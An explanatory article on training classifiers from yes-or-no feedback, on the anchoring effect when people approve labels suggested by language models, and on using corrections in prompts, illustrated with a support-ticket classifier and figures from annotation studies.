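The 47,000 answers and the retraining raised the number of CIFAR100 test images the model classified correctly from 5,147 to 7,376 out of 10,000, or one more image for every 21 answers.

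### Why confirmations teach so little

A guess is confirmed when the model already classifies the image correctly. Hu and colleagues conclude that the confirmed images were mostly easy ones, from which the model had little left to learn. This fits the hand calculation, where confirming a label with a probability of 0.95 hardly changed that label's score.

They also tried choosing which images to ask about. On CIFAR100, asking about the images with the most confident guesses led to 30,900 confirmations and an accuracy of 74.23%. Asking about the least confident guesses led to only 18,000 confirmations but a higher accuracy, 74.96%. Random selection had led to 25,300 confirmations and an accuracy of 73.76%. The run with the fewest confirmations therefore had the highest accuracy, which is expected if most confirmations teach the model little.

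The differences are small, though, and the order was different on Mini-ImageNet, where random selection was best at 45.54% and the least confident guesses gave 42.57%. That classifier started at 22% accuracy, so most of its uncertain guesses were presumably wrong, and a "no" still leaves 99 possible classes. A ticket classifier that is usually right is closer to the CIFAR100 case, so the company using it would probably gain more by sending employees the doubtful tickets than by having them confirm the obvious ones.

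Easy images may be only part of the explanation. In a 2023 follow-up, Hu and colleagues found that the classifier guessed some classes far more often than others, so the answers were also spread unevenly across classes. They asked about similar numbers of images from each guessed class and adjusted the loss for the remaining imbalance. This raised accuracy on ImageNet from 60.40% to 65.10%, about as much as the rejections had added, but added only 0.13 points on CIFAR100. In a support department, "billing" could get thousands of yes clicks while a rare label that the classifier never guesses gets none.

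The method also needs enough full labels to start with. When the researchers began with 1,000 full labels on CIFAR100 instead of 3,000, the final accuracy was 65.06%, below the baseline. The labels can come from a different dataset, however. In the follow-up, a classifier that had learned 345 classes from labelled clip art began with an accuracy of 54.5% on photographs. Unlike in 2020, the classifier could guess again after a rejection. Two rounds of yes-or-no answers, about one and a half answers per photograph, raised its accuracy to 83.7%, compared with 84.1% from training on full labels for all 120,906 photographs.

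Language models are first trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, so the most relevant result in the follow-up comes from a network already trained on unlabelled images. With the same budget in bits, this network reached 75.54% accuracy on ImageNet with yes-or-no answers and 74.05% with full labels. The 1.5-point advantage is smaller than the 2.2 points without the earlier training, though the two comparisons also use different training methods.

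In *One-bit Active Query with Contrastive Pairs*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues get more out of each rejection by also changing the embeddings. Their training pulls an image's embedding towards those of images in the same class and pushes it away from others. After a yes, the image moves towards labelled examples of the confirmed class. After a no, examples of the rejected class make up half of the images it moves away from. These comparisons are the most useful because the classifier had confused the image with that class. In the ticket example, rejecting "billing" would move the double-charge ticket away from known billing tickets and change how later clicks spread.

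Zhang and colleagues add a separate penalty on the rejected label, but switch it off once that label's probability falls below one divided by the number of classes, to avoid the harm of penalising a label that is already unlikely. They also choose images whose predicted class keeps changing during training, instead of relying on a single confidence score.

### Whether bits are a fair measure of cost

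Companies pay labellers for their time, but a budget measured in bits doesn't always reflect how long the work takes. In the published reviews of Hu and colleagues' 2020 paper, one reviewer objected that three yes-or-no answers could take longer than choosing one of eight classes, although both count as three bits. Another pointed out that someone who recognises a class at once can name it as quickly as confirm it, and asked for a realistic study of labelling. The first reviewer raised the paper's score after Hu and colleagues supplied more information.

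If a yes or no takes 2.72 seconds and a full label takes a minute, the ImageNet baseline's 128,000 labels would take 2,133 hours. The other budget's 30,000 labels and 977,000 yes-or-no answers would take 500 + 738 = 1,238 hours. The yes-or-no method therefore looks even better on ImageNet when the budgets are measured in time instead of bits.

But the labellers in the timing test had a precision of 92.3%, while the training used error-free answers. If people got 7.7% of the answers wrong, about 75,000 of the 977,000 would be false. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 2.2-point lead would remain with those errors. People choosing among 1,000 classes make mistakes too, so a fair test would need human answers for both methods.

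Comparing in bits favours the click too much when the list of labels is short. In Tsymbalov's support chat, one choice among five intents counts as the same number of bits as 2.32 clicks, but the choice takes 13.4 seconds and the clicks would take 15.8.

Counting every answer at its maximum value causes another problem. In their follow-up, Hu and colleagues prove that with 100 classes, a yes or no gives more information per bit of budget than a full label whenever the top guess has a probability of at least 0.28. They conclude that asking for a yes or no is more efficient in most cases. But the proof counts a full label as 6.64 bits even when the model is nearly sure of the answer and the label therefore carries much less information.

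If the ticket classifier with ten labels gives "billing" a probability of 0.95, a yes or no carries 0.29 bits. The full label carries the same 0.29 bits plus at most 0.05 × log2(9) = 0.16 bits from the 5% of cases where "billing" is wrong. If the nine other labels are about equally likely, the total is 0.45 bits, about one and a half times as much as the click. The company then gets more information per hour from the menu if picking a label takes less than about one and a half times as long as clicking yes or no. If one of the nine is the obvious second choice, the full label adds less, so picking it has to be quicker to match the click.

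### From images to language

The Reuters test shows that a simple text classifier can learn from yes or no answers. Other researchers have used such feedback to train language systems whose output is longer than a label.

Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, worked with a semantic parser, a program that turns a question into a formal database query. The questions were about places in the database of OpenStreetMap, a public map. Few people can read such queries, and a single no wouldn't show which part of a query was wrong. They therefore turned each query into a list of short statements about what it asked for, and people marked each statement right or wrong. This feedback gives the software much more than one bit per query, so it lies somewhere between a rejection and a correction.

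Lawrence and Riezler trained the parser on a log of these judgements. A product normally shows only its best guess, so the log lacks the random guesses that the Banditron learns from and has no useful probabilities to divide by. Rewarding the parser for making approved queries more likely can then raise the probability of every query in the log, including the bad ones. They therefore measured each logged query's probability relative to the others, so that raising all the probabilities together did not increase the reward. With this change, the human judgements improved the parser significantly.

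*Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering* (Gao, Choi and Artzi, 2022) tested a larger role for feedback in training models that answer a question by marking a passage in a given text. A model first trained on only a few labelled examples improved greatly after receiving feedback on its own answers. Models trained on one kind of text could also adapt to another without new labelled answers, much like the image classifier that moved from clip art to photographs. However, the feedback was simulated from existing labelled data.

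These results support training a ticket classifier on large numbers of clicks after it has learned the basics from full labels. They are weaker evidence about the effect of real employees' clicks, because the simulated answers came from labels that existed before the model made its guess. An employee sees the guess first and may lean towards agreeing with it.

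## People approving labels that a language model suggested

When people see a suggestion before they decide, their judgment tends to move toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. To measure it, researchers have to compare people who saw a suggestion with people who labelled the same texts without one.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara made this comparison in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), using more than 7,000 annotations from 410 paid online workers. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

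### An experiment with and without suggestions

The texts were 200 excerpts from conversations held in New York in 2022, in which residents talked about vaccine decisions and the help they got during the pandemic. Community workers had written a codebook that defined 20 labels, grouped under seven themes. The label "Employers", for example, was for speakers who mentioned their workplace as a factor in a health decision. Annotators ticked every label that applied, or none. For a partial repeat of the study, Schroeder and colleagues used 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston and a codebook with 41 labels.

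A control group saw only the excerpts and the codebook. Three other groups also saw labels that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had picked for each excerpt. One group saw the labels below the text, on a line beginning "Suggested tags:". Another saw the same line with the words "from AI" added. For the last group, the software highlighted GPT-4's choices among the answer options. All annotators could ignore the suggestions, and each was in only one group.

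In every group, five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Researchers often build ground truth from majority votes like this.

### What the suggestions changed

Schroeder and colleagues calculated what share of GPT-4's labels for an excerpt the annotators also chose, and averaged it over the excerpts. They repeated this with stricter rules than a majority:

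| Annotators who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Highlighting produced the 38% in the bottom row. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

The suggestions also changed how good GPT-4 appeared. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that people also gave) and recall (the share of people's labels that the model found). F1 is twice the number of shared labels, divided by the total number of labels given by the model and by people.

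One label, "Basing decisions on data", shows what happened. Without suggestions, a majority applied it to 4 excerpts. With the line of suggested tags, a majority applied it to 19. GPT-4's F1 on this label rose from 0.36 to 0.81. Both scores fit if GPT-4 had suggested the label for 18 excerpts, including all 4 that the control group found and 15 of the other group's 19:

without suggestions: 2 × 4 ÷ (18 + 4) = 0.36

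with suggestions: 2 × 15 ÷ (18 + 19) = 0.81

(A table in the paper lists 12 suggestions for this label, but 12 could not produce a score of 0.81.) GPT-4's answers were the same in both calculations, and only the ground truth had changed. Across all 20 labels, its average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79. When the researchers repeated the test with suggestions from Llama 3.1, a model made by Meta, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

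Anyone studying the conversations would also reach a different conclusion depending on which group's labels they used. In the control group's labels, data was clearly the rarest of three personal motives for vaccine decisions, but in the assisted group's labels it was as common as wanting to get back to normal.

The suggestions saved no time. The control group spent 54 seconds on each New York excerpt, and the groups that saw GPT-4's labels spent between 66 and 79 seconds. The assisted groups also answered a question about the quality of the suggestions, which may explain the difference. They reported more confidence in their answers.

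### Whether the suggestions misled people or helped them

These results could mean that people accepted labels they should have rejected. But the suggestions may also have helped them with an ambiguous task, in which case the control group's labels were worse.

There is good reason to doubt the control group. In a preliminary test, 15 people labelled the same New York excerpts, and their agreement ranged from low to medium, depending on the label. People who have to consider 20 labels also overlook some. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators went through more than 10,000 items by hand, and a language model later found labels they had missed, including "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that language models agreed with experts much more than online workers did, and that the workers' agreement with one another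 was barely better than chance.

Schroeder and colleagues also checked whether the assisted annotators had stopped paying attention. They gave every annotator two questions that nearly everyone in the preliminary test had answered the same way. About 11.6% of the answers were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups, so the assisted annotators were evidently still reading. But these questions had obvious answers, so they can't show what people do when an excerpt is ambiguous and the suggestion is plausible.

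Comparing the two models provides a better test. If suggestions only helped people apply the codebook, it shouldn't matter which model they came from. For "Employers", the published precision and recall imply that one model suggested the label for 24 excerpts and the other for 16, with 13 in common, so the models disagreed about 14. Yet people who saw GPT-4's list matched it with an F1 of 0.91, and people who saw Llama's list matched that one with an F1 of 0.96. Scores this high allow only a few differences between each group and its model, so for several of the 14 excerpts, the majority's label must have depended on which list people had seen.

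This is strong evidence that the approvals depended on the suggestions. It doesn't show how many of the added labels were false, since each list may have reminded people of reasonable labels that the other group never considered. That benefit would be smaller for the support tickets, where the employee judges one proposed label instead of searching through 20.

The effect may also be smaller in other settings. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a language model's labels for the sentiment and emotions in 40 texts, and agreed with 70% to 80% of them. When they labelled texts without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. Both results differ from Schroeder and colleagues' two main results, although the task was again subjective. However, two people and 40 texts are far too few to outweigh Schroeder and colleagues'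 experiment.

### Experts and questions with one right answer

Anchoring also occurs when the right answer is more clearly defined. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied people who corrected the output of a parser, a program that marks the grammatical structure of sentences. The corrected annotations were worse than those people made from scratch, and they made the parser look more accurate than it was.

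*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is the largest experiment with objective answers. In it, 2,784 online workers saw tables from company reports along with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the statement was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, for example from suppliers.) The researchers had written the statements themselves, so they knew which were false and why.

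People caught some kinds of errors much more often than others. They rejected 82% of the numbers with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. But they rejected only 31% of the errors they couldn't spot without understanding the rules for counting emissions. On one table, only 21% of people approved a correct statement that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the rules. Every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of anchoring from the difficulty of the questions.

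Half of the participants had to enter the right number whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer statements, so they let more errors through but made fewer false rejections, and their overall accuracy was no worse. A company that opens a menu of labels after every "no" might therefore get fewer "no" answers. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people reject labels and correct them, so that rejecting a label creates no extra work for the reviewer.

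Some expected influences had no clear effect, including a bonus for the most accurate tenth of the workers and whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. But people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating for each. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up, so a real system might make errors that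 are easier or harder to spot.

Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated those scans "unremarkable" 63% of the time without the AI and 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way, though each condition had only 30 ratings.

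Correcting a model's output can also save experts time. In *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023), experts needed 16.2 minutes to label a medical document themselves and 12.0 minutes to correct a language model's labels. According to *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), marking sentence structure from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting a parser's output.

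Trained annotators don't always defer to the model either. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), annotators marked which situation a sentence describes and who plays which role in it. They left only 6.61% of the model's annotations unchanged and rejected 19.68%. But a person has to read a detailed annotation to edit it, and can approve a ticket's label with one click without reading the ticket.

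### What an approval proves

How much an approval proves depends on how often the reviewer also approves wrong labels. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the ticket classifier is right 90% of the time and that a reviewer approves 98% of its right labels and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 tickets, 900 have the right label and the reviewer approves 882 of them. The other 100 have a wrong label and the reviewer approves 60. An approved label is then right with probability

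882 ÷ (882 + 60) = 0.936, or about 94%.

The probability was 90% before the click. The review removed 40 of the 100 errors, and the remaining 60 are now marked as checked by a person.

The 60% is the least certain of these figures, and it matters most:

| Wrong labels that the reviewer approves | All labels that the reviewer approves | Approved labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.2% | 98.9% |
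| 20% | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| 40% | 92.2% | 95.7% |
| 60% | 94.2% | 93.6% |
| 80% | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| 98% | 98.0% | 90.0% |

In the last row, the reviewer approves right and wrong labels equally often, so an approval is no evidence that the label is right. The middle column rises as the last one falls. A company that measured the classifier's accuracy by its approval rate would report the highest accuracy when its reviewers were paying the least attention.

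In Beck and colleagues' experiment, online workers approved 18% of the numbers with wrong digits and 69% of those that broke the counting rules. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and a reviewer approves 98% of its right labels. If the reviewer also approved 18% of its wrong labels, as the workers did with wrong digits, 98.0% of the approved labels would be right. If the reviewer approved 69% of them, as the workers did with broken counting rules, 92.7% would be right. A reviewer's approval can therefore be much weaker evidence against subtle mistakes than against obvious ones.

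The regular annotators in Tsymbalov's support chat were stricter. Tsymbalov reports that they approved 78% of the labels that the experts considered right and only 17% of those the experts considered wrong. If the classifier were right 90% of the time, 97.6% of their approvals would be correct. But out of 1,000 tickets, they would reject 195 right labels and 83 wrong ones, so only 30% of their rejections would be correct. In the actual benchmark, 72% of their rejections were correct, because the classifier made many more mistakes. The estimates for the better classifier assume that the annotators would be equally strict with it, although its remaining mistakes might be harder to see.

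False approvals do further harm if the company trains a model on them or reuses approved tickets as examples in the prompt. The calculation also assumes that reviewers try to judge whether the label is right, but chatbot users may approve what pleases them.

### Asking people before they see the suggestion

The most direct remedy is to have the employee choose a label before seeing the classifier's proposal. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* worked this way so that their first judgement stayed independent and the researchers could still compare it with the model's.

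Suppose that an employee working alone picks the right label 85% of the time, the classifier is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 76.5% of tickets and both are wrong on 1.5%. Even if they choose the same wrong label every time both are wrong, the labels they agree on are right in 76.5 ÷ 78 = 98% of cases. That is better than the 94% from the careless approvals, although this employee is wrong on 15% of tickets. The benefit shrinks if the employee and the classifier tend to be wrong on the same tickets.

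This takes more time because the employee has to choose from a menu for each ticket, but the company could do it for only a sample.

The software should also keep the first answer if the employee changes it later. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms alone and then looked again with an AI's assessment. They changed ratings about as often because the AI had pointed out something they had missed as because they trusted it more than themselves. An employee's second answer may therefore be more accurate, but only the first is independent evidence about the label.

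### Asking several people

A company could also require several employees to approve a label, as the company in Tsymbalov's paper does. If three reviewers with the illustrative rates above decide independently, they unanimously approve 94% of right labels and 22% of wrong ones. A label that all three approve is then right 97.5% of the time.

A majority vote would do worse than a single reviewer. When each reviewer has a 60% chance of approving a wrong label, at least three out of five approve it 68% of the time. Nearly all the right labels would also pass, and an approved label would be right 93% of the time, compared with 94% for a single reviewer. Voting helps catch an error only if most people would notice it on their own.

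A unanimous vote is weaker evidence for a label if every reviewer saw the same suggestion. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions and 38% when the software highlighted them. Someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that the codebook was clear and the labels reliable. In the extreme case, any suggestion that misleads one reviewer misleads all of them, and three approvals are no stronger evidence than one.

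### Using disagreement between models

Another approach is to run two models and show a person both answers when they differ. The person can't approve both, so they have to go back to the text. Yi (2026) argues in *Double Triangle Annotation* that this reduces anchoring. Yi tested the approach on a page of a French medical directory from 1887, with about 380 fields such as names and addresses. One reviewer settled the differences between one pair of models, and another did the same for a second pair. A final review then settled the differences between the two results. The models working alone got between 4% and 14% of the words wrong, while 0.3% of the words in the finished text were wrong.

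That is a large improvement, but Yi did not test whether a single suggestion would have led to more errors. One of the first two reviewers also did the final review. A directory entry that is hard to read still has the right answer printed on the page, whereas a ticket about a crash and a double charge may have two reasonable labels.

The second model mainly saves work, because the software accepts a label without review when the two models agree. Yi assumes that their errors are unrelated. With error rates of 8.7% and 4.4%, both would then be wrong on at most 0.4% of the fields. But models can misread a text in the same way. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and Llama matched each other with an F1 of 0.62, but matched the unassisted annotators with only 0.47 and 0.44. Either shared mistakes or noisy labels from those annotators would explain the gap.

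*A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models agreed on a wrong label. Three models sorted pieces of computer code, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed or had low confidence. In the task most like the ticket example, with five fixed categories, people reviewed a third of the cases and got all of them right. The labels the models agreed on, which nobody reviewed, were right 91.5% of the time. Overall accuracy was 94%, compared with 86% for the best single model. When the models had to invent categories for unusual code, 16% of the labels they agreed on were wrong.

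In *Human-Corrected Labels Learning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of selection for images. People correct only the images on which the models disagree, and the training method combines these corrections with the models' predictions. The researchers report more accurate classifiers and lower labour costs.

For the ticket classifier, disagreement between models is a sensible way to choose which tickets an employee should see, as long as the company doesn't treat agreement as proof that a label is correct. Yi also has people check a random sample of the labels on which the models agree, as do Yuan and colleagues.

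### Correcting a total without correcting the labels

If employees label a random sample of tickets without seeing the classifier's answers, the company can also use those labels to correct its totals, even though it never finds most of the mislabelled tickets.

Suppose the classifier files 3,000 of 10,000 tickets under "refund", and the company wants to know how many refund requests it really received. The sample provides two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of true refund requests that the classifier labels "refund", and specificity is the share of other tickets that it correctly leaves out. If sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.95, the classifier finds 80% of the refund requests and wrongly adds 5% of everything else. Its total therefore follows from the true share P:

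0.30 = 0.80 × P + 0.05 × (1 − P)

Solving for P gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978 that medical researchers developed for screening tests:

P = (labelled share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.333

The company received about 3,333 refund requests. The classifier found 2,667 of them, missed 667 and mislabeled 333 other tickets as refund requests (the figures are rounded). We can't tell from the formula which tickets the classifier got wrong.

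Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* describes how a language model checked about 4,000 records of poor recommendations on the job site to see whether information that the matching system could already represent would have fixed them. The model labeled 56.4% as fixable this way. People reviewed about 100 records, which gave the model an estimated sensitivity of 73.5% and specificity of 77.8%. Correcting for these error rates raised the share to 66.6%, which suggests the original figure was about ten points too low. But because people reviewed so few records, the 95% confidence interval ran from 47.9% to 85.3%, almost 19 points in either direction.

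The result becomes less stable as sensitivity plus specificity gets closer to one, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. This matters if a company applies it to approval clicks. In the illustrative example, reviewers approved 94.2% of the labels. Treating the reviewer as the test, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.40, the formula gives

(0.942 + 0.40 − 1) ÷ (0.98 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.90,

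which is the classifier's true accuracy. But if the company believed that its reviewers approved 70% of wrong labels instead of 60%, the same approvals would give 86%. It can find out which figure is right only by comparing some of the clicks with reliable labels.

The sample also has to represent all the tickets. A sample of tickets that employees flagged as doubtful would make the classifier look worse than it is. Anchoring can make it look better, because people who see the classifier's answers before labelling might agree with many of its mistakes. If that happened with the refund sample, sensitivity could appear to be 0.92 and specificity 0.98, and the corrected total would be 3,111 instead of 3,333.

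With a good sample, the company can base its refund budget on the right number. But the classifier's weights haven't changed, so it will keep missing one refund request in five.

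## Putting the correction in the prompt

A company can use a correction straight away, without training the model, by adding it to the prompt as an example. When a model adapts to examples in its prompt, researchers call it in-context learning.

LangChain, the company behind a platform called LangSmith, describes this practice in a tutorial. The classifier there sorts GitHub issues (reports about a piece of software) by their titles:

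1. The model labels a title, and the platform records the result under an ID.
2. A user approves the label or supplies the right one.
3. One automatic rule copies every approved result into a dataset of good examples. Another copies every corrected result, with the user's label in place of the model's.
4. Before the model labels the next title, the software loads the dataset and writes its examples into the prompt.

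In the tutorial, the model labels an issue as a bug, and the user changes the label to "documentation". The model then labels a similar issue correctly. LangChain concludes that the model has learned to file anything about documentation under that label, even if it is a bug. But the model would also have labeled that one similar issue correctly if it had learned a much narrower rule.

Neither rule saves a bare rejection, so this setup doesn't use it. The first rule also saves false approvals, which then become examples for the model to imitate.

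### Which corrections the model sees

A prompt can hold only a limited number of past examples. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) calculated how many past bank enquiries, each with the model's label and the feedback on it, would fit into a prompt for Llama 3.1. About 4,000 tokens had room for 34, which a support department could collect in a morning, and 128,000 tokens had room for 1,673.

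LangChain therefore suggests including only the stored examples most similar in meaning to the new text. The software can turn each text into an embedding, compare the new embedding with the stored ones and put the closest few into the prompt.

Retrieval fixes repeats and close matches first. Suppose the memory holds 200 corrected tickets, and the three most similar to a new ticket go into the prompt. If the double-charge ticket arrives again, its similarity to the stored copy is 1, so the correction is certain to appear. It will probably also appear for "You billed me twice in April". It is less likely to appear for the customer who cancelled in May and wants June's payment back. That ticket's similarity to the double-charge ticket was 0.5 in the earlier example, so three closer tickets in the memory would push the correction out of the prompt.

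A correction in the prompt can also do less damage than a gradient step, because it affects only the tickets for which the software retrieves it. But when the memory holds only one correction, a search for the three closest examples will return it for every ticket, no matter how different, so the software needs to require a minimum similarity.

A stored correction can be wrong for a new request even when the request closely matches the one that was corrected. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) gives an example from database queries. A model asked for people aged "at least 18" writes a condition that leaves out the 18-year-olds, and the memory stores the corrected condition. A later request for people "strictly above 18" looks almost identical, but applying the correction would make a right answer wrong. The method therefore stores the circumstances in which each correction applies, and uses a trained selector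 that can reject every stored record. The method can also run both versions of a query to check that the correction helps, which isn't possible for a ticket's label.

### Showing the model its mistake

LangChain's second rule discards the model's wrong label. In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) found that keeping the wrong label usually didn't help. They had expected it to help by showing the model what it tends to get wrong.

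The researchers used 17 datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment, topics and hate speech, and four models with six to eight billion weights: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and GPT-J. An ordinary prompt contained eight texts with their correct labels. A corrective prompt contained the same eight texts, each followed by the model's predicted label and then the correct one. It ended with the new text and the model's first prediction for it, and the model had to fill in the correct label. They varied how many of the eight predictions were wrong.

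They scored the answers with macro-F1, which is the F1 score averaged over the labels so that rare ones count as much as common ones. For Llama, their published results average out as follows over the 17 datasets:

| Examples the model had got wrong | Right labels only | Predicted and right labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| 2 of 8 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| 4 of 8 | 64.7 | 61.5 |
| 6 of 8 | 63.1 | 46.5 |
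| 8 of 8 | 63.3 | 21.4 |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the fall to the swapped labels disrupting the model's understanding of the task. But a model that no longer understood the task would be guessing, which gives a score of about 50 on a balanced dataset with two labels. Llama's scores were much closer to what it would have got by reversing its first answers. On customer reviews, which are either positive or negative, it scored 91.1 with ordinary examples and 8.0 when all eight examples were corrections. Reversing each first answer would have given about 8.9. On the other two balanced datasets with two labels, reversal would have given about 18.2 and 14.0, and Llama scored 14.8 and 12.9.

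The predicted label was wrong in all eight examples, so the model apparently learned to reject whatever label was predicted. That rule fits every example in the prompt but fails on new texts, because about nine in ten of the first predictions on customer reviews were right.

A company can avoid the problem by leaving out the wrong label, as LangChain does, or by including enough confirmed examples. With two corrections among the eight examples, Llama's average was the same in both formats. The risk is greatest when a memory stores only corrections and shows the model's wrong label with each one.

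In the table's middle column, texts that the model had got wrong were no more useful as ordinary examples than texts it had got right, and the small decline was not statistically significant at the researchers' 1% threshold. So a corrected ticket helps the model classify an unrelated text about as much as any other labelled ticket does. But the researchers chose their examples at random, so they didn't test the near matches for which a correction should help most.

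### Where stored corrections did help

DBpedia, one of the 17 datasets, has 14 topics. When four of the eight examples were corrections, showing the wrong label beside the right one raised Llama's score from 80.5 to 84.6. With six corrections, it rose from 81.6 to 86.6. Qwen2.5 gained 7.3 points with four corrections and 3.5 with six, while GPT-J lost 1.8 and 14.8. With eight corrections, all four models' scores fell sharply on DBpedia too, and Llama's dropped to 12.8.

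A correction may show the model which two of DBpedia's 14 topics it mixes up. When the only labels are "positive" and "negative", the right label already implies the wrong one, so showing both adds no information. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense did not test this explanation. If it is correct, support tickets with ten or 250 labels are closer to the DBpedia case, as long as the prompt also contains confirmed examples.

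*Memory Is All You Need* (2025) reports a more general improvement from a different format. The model labelled a fifth of each dataset one text at a time and received feedback based on the true labels. Its labels, the feedback and its replies stayed in the prompt while it labelled the rest. This significantly improved the annotations of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, but a hurried employee's clicks would be less accurate than this feedback.

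### Learning from right or wrong alone

A correction always gives the model the right label to copy. Monea and colleagues tested whether a model can also learn from a prompt containing bandit feedback, which shows only whether each guess was right. One of their five tasks was Banking77, a set of bank customers' enquiries with 77 possible intents. The model guessed the intent of each enquiry without ever seeing the list of intents or a labelled example. Software generated the feedback from the true labels, so it contained no errors.

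The obvious method, keeping every past guess and its feedback in the prompt, failed. Llama 3.1's accuracy on new enquiries fell from 17.2% to 10.4% over 10,000 enquiries.

Putting the correction in the prompt worked after two changes. The software kept only the approved guesses, and it gave each one a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the prompt for each new enquiry. The prompts therefore varied, which led the model to try different labels. Llama reached 66.0% with this method, compared with 84.6% when the prompt held as many true labels as would fit.

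The researchers also changed what the software kept, while still drawing a random tenth each time:

| Past guesses in the prompt | Llama's final accuracy on Banking77 |
|---|---|
| Approved only | 66.0% |
| Approved and rejected | 45.8% |
| Approved and rejected, with 10% of the feedback reversed | 39.4% |
| All guesses, without feedback | 30.8% |
| All guesses, with all the feedback reversed | 28.2% |
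| Rejected only | 21.4% |

Adding the rejected guesses lowered the score by 20 points, even though the prompt clearly marked them as wrong. Rejections helped the image classifier because the software used each one to lower a specific probability. A prompt has no such mechanism, so the model has to infer from the text that it should avoid the rejected label, and it can still copy that label from the prompt.

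The approvals were so useful because the software sorted the guesses, so the model didn't need to interpret the feedback. An approved guess is a correctly labelled example, and a prompt made up of approved guesses looks like an ordinary in-context learning prompt. But someone still has to give the feedback. Llama made 4,613 mistakes, so about 5,400 of the 10,000 clicks were approvals, and a single approval would have added only one example to the prompt.

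Monea and colleagues report a rise from 17.2% to 30.8% without feedback, though they describe such gains as negligible. Some of the improvement therefore came from seeing typical enquiries and label names. Feedback accounted for most of it, and the evidence is clearer when the labels are meaningless codes, such as "label5". With these labels, approvals alone raised Llama's accuracy on Banking77 from 2.0% to as much as 45.4%, and the researchers saw no improvement without feedback. A company whose departments have internal code numbers could use approvals in the same way.

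Larger models did better. The smallest version of Qwen2.5, with half a billion weights, reached 36.4% on Banking77, and the largest, with 72 billion, reached 79.4%.

More recent papers disagree about whether models use the feedback itself. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model a numerical score after each attempt at a task and showed it the full record of attempts and scores before its next attempt. The answers improved as the record grew. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks and found nearly the same improvement when they reversed the scores, made them random or removed them. Shuffled or corrupted records of past attempts worked as well as real ones.

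An improvement over time therefore doesn't prove that a model is learning from its scores. This is less of a problem for the method that keeps only approved guesses, because the software filters the guesses before they reach the model. For the ticket classifier, it is safer to use clicks to select the examples in the prompt than to write "the employee clicked no" and rely on the model to interpret it correctly.

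### What a written reason adds

An employee could write, "This is a refund, because the customer wants money back," instead of only clicking no. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much faster a learner can learn when feedback contains more than a score.

In their main example, the learner has to find a hidden solution with L steps, and each step has S possible versions. They measure the difficulty by the longest series of attempts in which each attempt could still reveal something that the feedback on the earlier ones had left open. The table gives the growth rate they derive for each kind of feedback. The last two columns put numbers into these rates, leaving out constant factors:

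| Feedback after each attempt | Growth rate | Four steps with ten versions each | One label out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 10,000 | 10 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 40 | 10 |
| The right version of the first wrong step | L | 4 | 1 |
| The whole solution | constant | 1 | 1 |

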